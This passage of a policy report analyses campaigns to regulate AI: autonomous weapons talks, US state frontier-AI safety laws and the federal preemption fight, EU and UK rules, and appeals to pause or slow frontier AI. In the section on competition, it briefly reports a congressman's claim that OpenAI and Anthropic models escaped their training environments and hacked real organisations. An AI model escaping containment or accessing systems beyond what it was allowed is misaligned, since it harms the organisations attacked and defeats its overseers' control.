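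Russia's stalling explains the cancelled meetings, the lost time and perhaps some of the weak wording, but the demand for binding rules would probably have failed even if Russia had given way. The United States had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier and had its own non-binding proposal. Its objection would have been enough to defeat the mandate, as would an Israeli one.

China's position is harder to determine. The Guardian lists China and Iran among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to, yet both had abstained in October. Excélsior quotes a French researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who regards China's position as deliberately ambiguous, since it favours a binding instrument only when conditions are ripe. China risks nothing by saying this while other countries are certain to block one. France took a similarly safe position in October, when it joined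 49 other countries in calling human control over the use of force urgent. It then reportedly argued in Geneva for an agreement without legal force. A consensus rule lets governments avoid showing what they would do if their own vote decided the matter.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Many campaigners have lost patience with the CCW. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published the day the conference ended, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, called for taking the issue elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in РБК-Україна's report that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. They took about that long over both landmines and cluster munitions.

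There are three ways to leave, fully or partly. The mildest uses the convention's own Article 8. According to Stop Killer Robots, if a majority of the 128 members agree to a written proposal, the UN must convene a negotiating conference. That means 65 states, and 70 had already said they were ready to negotiate. However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, which was by consensus. Opponents could therefore claim a veto at the end, but they could no longer stop negotiations from starting.

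A treaty could also go through the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3 a few days later. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. A group of willing governments could also negotiate on their own, as some did in Oslo.

A treaty seems quite achievable by one of these routes. Its effects are much less certain, and the earlier treaties suggest some benefits and a limit.

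The main benefit of the treaties is the pressure they put on countries that don't join. The United States hardly used antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016 as orders fell and investors and politicians objected. The treaties probably contributed to both, although American restraint on mines began before the 1997 mine ban treaty. Stern reported in 2021 that campaigners hoped to repeat this with autonomous weapons by first uniting the willing states and then pressing the rest.

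The stigma against cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines restrained the United States only while it had little need for them. When Ukraine ran short of weapons, the Biden administration sent it cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer comparison for a weapon that states consider vital. A conference under the General Assembly adopted it with 122 votes in favour, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and China has since enlarged its arsenal considerably. The treaty gives non-nuclear states a legal way to reject the weapon, but there is little sign that it has changed the nuclear powers' behaviour. The nuclear freeze campaign likewise did not stop the American build-up.

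Autonomous weapons look closer to nuclear weapons than to landmines in their importance to leading armies, and they are harder to police than either. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but would need a drone's software and records of the attack to know whether it chose its own target. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how far a person was involved. AI's civilian uses also make it harder to agree on what to restrict. Stigma against autonomous weapons looks weak so far. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathise with its defence against Russia.

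A treaty without the main powers could do less than a weak agreement with them. If, hypothetically, countries outside a treaty owned 90 of every 100 autonomous weapons, a ban that every member obeyed would remove only 10. A voluntary code signed by all countries would do more if it persuaded them to give up 15. This is the best argument for staying in the CCW, but it assumes that a voluntary code would change anything, and that Russia and the United States would accept one strong enough to matter. Their record since 2021 gives little reason to expect that they would.

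The share outside the treaty isn't fixed, though, and depends heavily on Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. All but South Korea joined the landmine ban, so that treaty included several countries with serious armies and arms industries. All six reportedly argued against binding law on autonomous weapons. If they also stayed out of an independent treaty, its members would mostly be countries that weren't going to build the weapons anyway, and even 120 signatories would change very little on the battlefield. If four or five of them joined, the treaty would restrict some important producers and exporters, and American officials would face objections from allies whose bases and cooperation they need. Campaigners who want to leave Geneva could learn more by asking those six governments what they would sign than by adding another small state to the majority they already have.

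## AI safety laws and the dispute over federal preemption

A campaign for an AI safety law can begin in a single state legislature, whereas a weapons treaty needs dozens of governments. AI safety campaigners want to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a developer losing control of its model. They direct most of their demands at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

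Since 2025, several American states have adopted at least part of what these campaigners wanted. The campaigners have also had to defend state laws against preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

### What governments want from AI

President Donald Trump set out the federal government's aims in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025 and which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had described his state's position a year earlier, when he vetoed an AI safety bill. The table compares these and other official documents.

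| Interest | Federal government | States |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Trump's order credits AI policy with trillions of dollars of investment | Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California |
| Military and economic competition | The order makes "global AI dominance" the country's policy | States have no armies, though Newsom defended a state role in security risks |
| Child protection | The order rules out proposals to override state child safety laws | California and New York regulated companion chatbots in 2025 |
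| Public acceptance | Little beyond a promise to safeguard communities | California legislators cited public trust as a reason for transparency |

President Joe Biden also called for American leadership in AI, in his national security memorandum of October 2024, so the case for a state interest doesn't rest on one president's order. Officials of both parties tied that leadership to security and the economy, so it passes the test for a core interest. They disagreed about whether safety rules would damage it. Biden's officials thought that rules would help people trust and adopt AI, while Trump called Biden's policy an attempt to paralyse the industry. A campaign for the same safety rule could therefore change from being aligned with state interests to being opposed to them when a new president took office.

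State officials also want growth, but they don't have to compete with China. Their main worry is that developers will move away or expand elsewhere, and California has the most to lose if they do. Legislators in Illinois, by contrast, can regulate companies that mostly pay their taxes somewhere else.

Public acceptance is the hardest of these interests to define. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey shows that regulation is popular, but that alone doesn't make it a core interest.

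Federal officials' views also changed during 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the White House had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and describes a remarkable shift after the announcement. By early June, Trump had signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The federal interest in security had not changed, but some safety measures now seemed to serve it. Campaigners had argued this for years, but the administration seems to have been persuaded only by the new model.

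### What California dropped between 2024 and 2025

California has had two serious frontier AI safety bills, both by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The table relies mainly on the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
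|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must adopt one before training a model | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn their models off | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Incident reports to the state's emergency office |

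The earlier bill would also have exposed developers to liability if models they controlled caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He mainly objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection probably didn't decide the veto, because SB 53, which he later signed, is at least as narrow. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserves its main duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The bigger difference is that SB 53 demands much less of those companies. Newsom had also warned against curtailing innovation, and his concern for growth explains the two decisions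 better than his objection about model size does.

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of academics and other experts, which recommended in June 2025 that the state "trust but verify" what developers said about safety. Wiener based SB 53 on its report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists how legislators weakened the bill to address opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. The maximum penalty for one violation is now at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue ($1 million out of $500 million), and a much smaller share for the biggest companies.

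Newsom's change of position mattered most, because legislators had already passed SB 1047 comfortably. Anthropic said in 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs, but it did not endorse a bill until SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Most of the industry's trade associations did not change position, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce were still listed as opponents in September 2025.

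Advocates did win the adoption of a law, SB 53. Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, co-sponsored it with the youth-led group Encode and the Secure AI Project. The law now requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow their own plans. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report them to the authorities.

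The law's effect on what developers do is probably smaller than this list suggests. Anthropic (2025) wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Its best argument for the law was that a developer under competitive pressure might otherwise cut back its safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 only partly prevents this. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that makes a material change to its safety plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can still replace a strict promise with a lax one if it does so openly.

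### What developers' support implies

When a company endorses a law that will bind it, the simplest explanation is that the law won't cost it much, which fits SB 53 fairly well. A developer that already publishes safety plans also benefits if its less careful rivals have to do the same. A company may also support a mild law because it fears a stricter one later.

Anthropic's later conduct fits the simplest explanation less well. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for the government to block the release of models that fail. *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the essay at length. These rules could delay Anthropic's own products, so the company's support for a demand doesn't prove that the demand is weak. Anthropic might still gain if testing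 hurt its competitors more.

Industry opposition is also a poor measure of how strong a demand is. Trade associations fought SB 813, a bill on independent assessments of AI systems, even though the version before the Assembly in July created no liability merely for failing to meet its standards. These associations have to represent their most reluctant members, and they lose little by objecting to a bill. A better measure is what the demand would force a developer to do differently.

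On that measure, the laws that followed SB 53 have been a modest step forward:

- New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.
- Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 with almost no opposition. It adds a duty to hire an independent auditor, who checks whether a developer is complying with its own policies.
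- California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September 2026, prepare for audits without requiring them. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, which the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes as voluntary.

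The Illinois audit goes furthest, but a developer with weak policies could easily pass it. California has not restored the audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53.

### The fight over preemption

Technology companies generally prefer one national rulebook to fifty state ones. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with no national rules to replace them, which would have suited the companies even better. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from Trump's budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

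That margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed preemption. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it. His compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn had collapsed the day before, when she decided that it left children and musicians unprotected, and senators had nothing to gain by defending a measure that was going to fail. A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

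Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, but said it should not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, AI computing and data centre infrastructure, or state governments' own use of AI.

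A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this argument within days. The threats may still have had some effect. In Utah, a bill modelled on the California and New York laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad law against AI discrimination with a much weaker one, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. But Colorado's governor, a Democrat, had also wanted to weaken the law, so federal pressure may not have been decisive.

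On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would impose federal safety duties on the largest developers and, for three years, bar state laws that regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models.

The opposing coalition was broad. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised a letter from more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, as the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* reported. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt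 Some State Laws*. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft couldn't even serve as a basis for discussion.

Both sides overstated their case. Demand Progress said that the bill would impose a federal ban on state AI regulation, but the draft left most state rules on the use of AI in place. The letter was more accurate in denying that the few state laws on frontier models conflicted, since New York and Illinois had largely followed California. On the other side, CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expected from faster adoption of AI. More than nine-tenths of the estimated saving therefore depends on his assumptions about how state laws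 affect adoption.

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft and introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with a much narrower preemption clause. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers only in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. The change removed much of what unions and privacy groups had objected to. AI safety advocates faced a more difficult trade, because the bill would override the laws they had just won but replace them with stronger ones.

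The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit and would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, the advocate Nat Purser said she had had concerns about the June draft but considered the act the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

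On 19 November Trahan published a revision that makes the bill a federal minimum, or "floor". For example, the federal law might require one audit a year, while one state requires two and another requires none. Under the July version, developers would face one audit a year in both states, whereas a floor would let the stricter state keep requiring two. Laws that differ in kind are harder to compare. A state might require faster reports of fewer types of incident, and somebody would have to decide whether that protected people more or less than the federal rule.

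Campaigners can claim more credit for the July change than for the November one. In July, Obernolte and Trahan had just been through weeks of public criticism, and Purser attributed the improvements to their engagement with critics, though Trahan's office chose which statements to publish. The November revision came 16 days after an election in which Democrats won the House, so Trahan no longer needed Republican votes to pass the bill there. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet signed on to the changes. The full text was still unpublished at the end of November, and neither chamber had passed any version.

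### Whether states moved to safer subjects

If Trump's order frightened state legislators, their laws should have shifted towards the subjects it exempted. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Scott Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted the laws that states had enacted by 1 July in each year.

| By 1 July | 2025 | 2026 |
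|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| Data centre laws enacted | 27 | 28 |
| States that enacted an AI law | 39 | 29 |

The number of AI laws fell by about 10%, and the number of states that enacted one fell by about a quarter. The subjects also changed. Only California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, but 14 states passed these or similar laws in the first half of 2026. Eight of those states were under full Republican control and six were under full Democratic control. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump's order had criticised by name, almost disappeared.

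Brennen thinks the order may have influenced these choices, though child safety and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway. Parents had heard alarming stories about chatbots, and residents were complaining about electricity bills. The number of data centre laws hardly changed, although many of the new ones restricted the industry instead of offering it tax breaks.

Legislative calendars also make the drop in the number of states less striking. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session on 1 July. Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten states by which the total fell.

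Comparing states by how much they stood to lose is a better test of the threat, and Brennen found no clear sign that those with the most to lose held back most. States that had passed AI laws were due an average of $742 million from the broadband fund, against $921 million for those that hadn't. That gap is consistent with the threat having worked, but it depends on California. Brennen expected California to pass a law later in the year, which would reverse the pattern, to $874 million against $780 million. Party also made little difference. About 61% of the states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

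The order didn't stop New York or Illinois from adopting rules on catastrophic risk, a subject it hadn't exempted. Utah's stalled bill is better evidence of intimidation than any national total, because the memo addressed that bill directly. To find out how common intimidation was, researchers could compare bills drafted before and after 11 December 2025 and ask sponsors why they dropped the bills that they did.

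### The elections of November 2026

Both sides of the dispute put a lot of money into the midterm elections. Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter regulation. Its funders include Amodei and the frontier developer Anthropic, so it isn't purely a civil society group. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and other technology executives, supported candidates who seemed likely to prefer light federal rules. NDTV Profit reported the spending in the week of the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

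| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future seems to have done much better, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose it backed 40 candidates who were almost certain to win, of whom 38 won, and 8 in close races, of whom 3 won. It would have its 41 winners but would have lost most of the races in which money could have mattered. A group that backed only those 8 close-race candidates would have a win rate of 38%. Estimating either group's influence would require comparing its candidates' results with what forecasters expected before it spent any money.

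A campaign group may help elect a candidate who does not support its policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Some of the candidates it supported had hardly any record on AI.

Leading the Future's most important result may have been the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. In June it spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million on his behalf. Other legislators may conclude that writing an AI safety law puts their careers at risk. But the race also caused a backlash, and after many OpenAI employees objected, the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress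 with Public First's support, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

The national result probably mattered more than either group. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and in a wave that large, many candidates win regardless of who pays for their advertising. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Public support and a friendly majority are not enough for AI safety campaigners to win a federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. Trump remains president until January 2029, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto. The difficulty of getting a bill through Congress also protects state laws, because preempting them would require one. For the next two years, opponents of preemption probably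 have a better chance of keeping existing state laws than of winning much more from the federal government.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union had already passed the kind of broad AI law that American campaigners lack, but later delayed an important part of it. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed most of these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

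The delay served an interest that European officials had already stated. In September 2024, Mario Draghi warned in a report requested by the European Commission that Europe was falling behind economically, partly because of heavy regulation. The Commission also had a practical excuse, because the technical standards companies needed were late. More than 100 civil society groups opposed its plans to loosen digital rules but did not prevent the delay. The same amending law banned AI tools that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. So the EU, like Trump in his order, treated child protection differently from rules it thought would hold back growth.

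The delay is a smaller defeat than a repeal would have been, since the duties remain in the law. But it gives companies more than an extra year to ask for further changes.

Britain has no general AI law to delay. On 1 December 2026 ten organisations and research centres, including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the legal reform group JUSTICE, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask for one. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) sets out five demands:

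1. Binding duties on everyone involved in making and using AI.
2. A ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights.
3. An independent regulator with enough power and money to do its job.
4. Ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.
5. No exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

Some of these demands conflict with the government's aims much more than others. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, and the convention lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so ratifying it would require them to give up little. Ministers would be much more likely to resist a law without exemptions, because it could restrict the police, border officials and intelligence agencies.

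The letter cites human rights and polls showing that the public wants regulation. It doesn't argue that a law would help the economy, although it notes that the government calls AI a major priority. The letter also followed up a parliamentary committee's report that had recommended legislation. The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November and was 17 days late when the groups wrote.

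## Calls to slow or halt frontier AI

The AI laws described so far let developers train more capable models as fast as they like, provided they publish safety plans, report incidents or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. Some campaigners want training to slow down or stop. Their demand conflicts with American policy more directly than any safety rule, because President Trump presents AI as a race the United States must win against China.

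### Pause, slowdown and prohibition

The drawbacks of slowing AI development depend heavily on who else slows down. In a unilateral pause, one country's developers stop while their rivals continue, whereas in a coordinated slowdown the main AI powers agree to go slower together.

| What happens over the next six months | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the Americans pause | None |
| Both countries pause | Six months |
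| Both promise to pause, but China secretly works at half speed | Three months |

The leader loses little of its lead in a coordinated slowdown unless somebody cheats. But the slowdown delays the revenue and military uses that better models would have brought.

Campaigners for a prohibition want to ban one kind of AI, usually superintelligence, which would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. Companies could keep selling their current products, and the government would give up a future advantage of unknown size. Opponents of nuclear power generally found it easier to stop an unbuilt plant than to close a working one, which is mildly encouraging for this demand. But a prohibition adopted by only one country would amount to a unilateral pause that starts later.

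### Five appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hardly any leaders of AI companies signed apart from Elon Musk, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Musk founded another AI company, xAI, soon afterwards. The organisers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No major lab paused, and no government forced one to. The letter did not include a way to check which labs had complied, so any lab that paused risked being the only one to do so.

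The Future of Life Institute's next big appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, was shorter and more drastic. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among them. The institute also lists Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces, along with tens of thousands of others. The statement doesn't specify how much consensus would be enough or how to measure buy-in, so an official could reasonably expect the ban to last indefinitely. The federal government didn't change course. Trump had made global AI dominance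 official policy in January 2025, and he restated that aim in December.

The same prohibition is one of 34 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026). A government could accept most of the others much more easily, such as off-switches, labels on AI-generated content, protection for children, and legal liability for developers. The declaration also rejects industry self-regulation and demands independent oversight of highly autonomous systems. Dawn reports that Bannon signed it alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the progressive group Public Citizen. In the organisers' own poll, described on the declaration's website, 69% of respondents favoured the prohibition and 9% opposed it. The pollsters also asked people to choose between human control and an approach that emphasised speed and minimal regulation,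 a framing that may have encouraged agreement. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's work as "doomerism" that would cede ground to China.

The first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026, worked at leading AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. About a quarter signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list posted that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In the letter, automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which could make progress too fast for people to control.

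The letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, though they did not ask anyone to do so yet. The Decoder explains that they wanted this because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, so this was not strictly a civil society campaign. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter a week later, when it had more than 1,300 signatures (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026)).

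Team Human, a campaign by online video creators, began on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It asks followers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the center plans to deliver the signatures to legislators. The creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined, but many people subscribe to several channels, and watching a video about AI takes much less commitment than voting on the issue.

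### What the Trump administration offered instead

Trump has refused to slow AI development even when the developers asked. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown to let safety research catch up. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. The next day, Trump said that the country had to keep its lead over China and blamed "negative forces" for worrying people. He reasoned that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

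He accepted two milder measures that month. One was a voluntary accord on internal controls that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed in late September (Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026)). Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By the end of 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to computer systems. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then.

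The other measure was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the two governments agreed to hold by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

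Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement wasn't entirely new, since Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", remarking that superintelligence "may be too super", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. On the same trip, he said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

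The table compares these measures with what campaigners asked for.

| Demand | White House accord | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023 letter) | No | No |
| Prohibition on superintelligence (2025 statement, 2026 declaration) | No | No |
| Independent oversight (2026 declaration) | Partly: outside auditors, whom the companies hire | No |
| Tools for pacing AI development (employees' letter) | Barely: companies monitor their own models | A small part, if the testing methods and incident channel materialise |
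| Slowdown by international agreement (Team Human) | No | No, though "guardrails" could lead to talks about one |

Nobody has won a slowdown. The employees, who asked for much less, may have won a small part of their request, although governments could use shared testing methods only to measure how dangerous a model is, not to slow its development. The employees' influence is also doubtful, because the two governments had discussed AI risks before the letter.

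### The argument from competition

Many people expect these campaigns to fail for a reason that better organising can't fix. The argument is simple:

1. Leadership in AI is a core state interest.
2. Slowing down forfeits that leadership.
3. States do not forfeit core interests.
4. So no campaign can make a leading state slow down.

American officials of both parties have treated AI leadership as vital to security and the economy, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that faster progress could also endanger both. Gottheimer justified his support for the employees' letter by saying that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. State legislators called such behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

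The federal government had already held models back for security reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities too sensitive. These measures restricted who could use the models, not how fast companies could build the next ones, and export controls partly serve to protect a lead. The incidents seem to have persuaded officials to watch AI more closely, but there is much less sign that they concluded its development should slow down.

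The claim that slowing down forfeits leadership is true if one country pauses alone, but doubtful if its rivals pause too. Companies face a similar problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather both slowed down than both raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Promises don't solve this problem, but inspections can if they catch cheating before the cheater gains an advantage.

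Rival states have agreed to limit weapons before. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing it. Even verified limits can end, as when the United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

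AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Satellites can detect the very large data centres needed to train leading models, and inspectors could count the chips inside. But a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers, and an inspector who could tell them apart might also learn how the model works. Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a limit on hardware would gradually become less effective. These problems may be solvable, and the employees requested roughly this work in their letter. Until someone solves them, American officials can reasonably doubt that the other side would keep to a mutual slowdown.

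Even with perfect verification, slowing AI would have an economic cost. According to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day after Democrats won the midterm elections and investors worried about tighter limits on AI. Other news may have contributed. But if investors sell when they suspect a slowdown, a government has reason to fear how they would react if it agreed to one. John Dryzek expected the need for growth to constrain officials in this way.

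### Technologies that protesters helped to stop

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) disputes the remaining premise, that states don't forfeit core interests. He looked for technologies that, like AI, had powerful backers, but that governments, companies or universities restrained after protests. For each, he estimated how much protest raised the probability of restraint, which is close to this report's definition of influence. The table gives most of his estimates.

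| Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment in cooling the planet | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift on nuclear weapons | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear power phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
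| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
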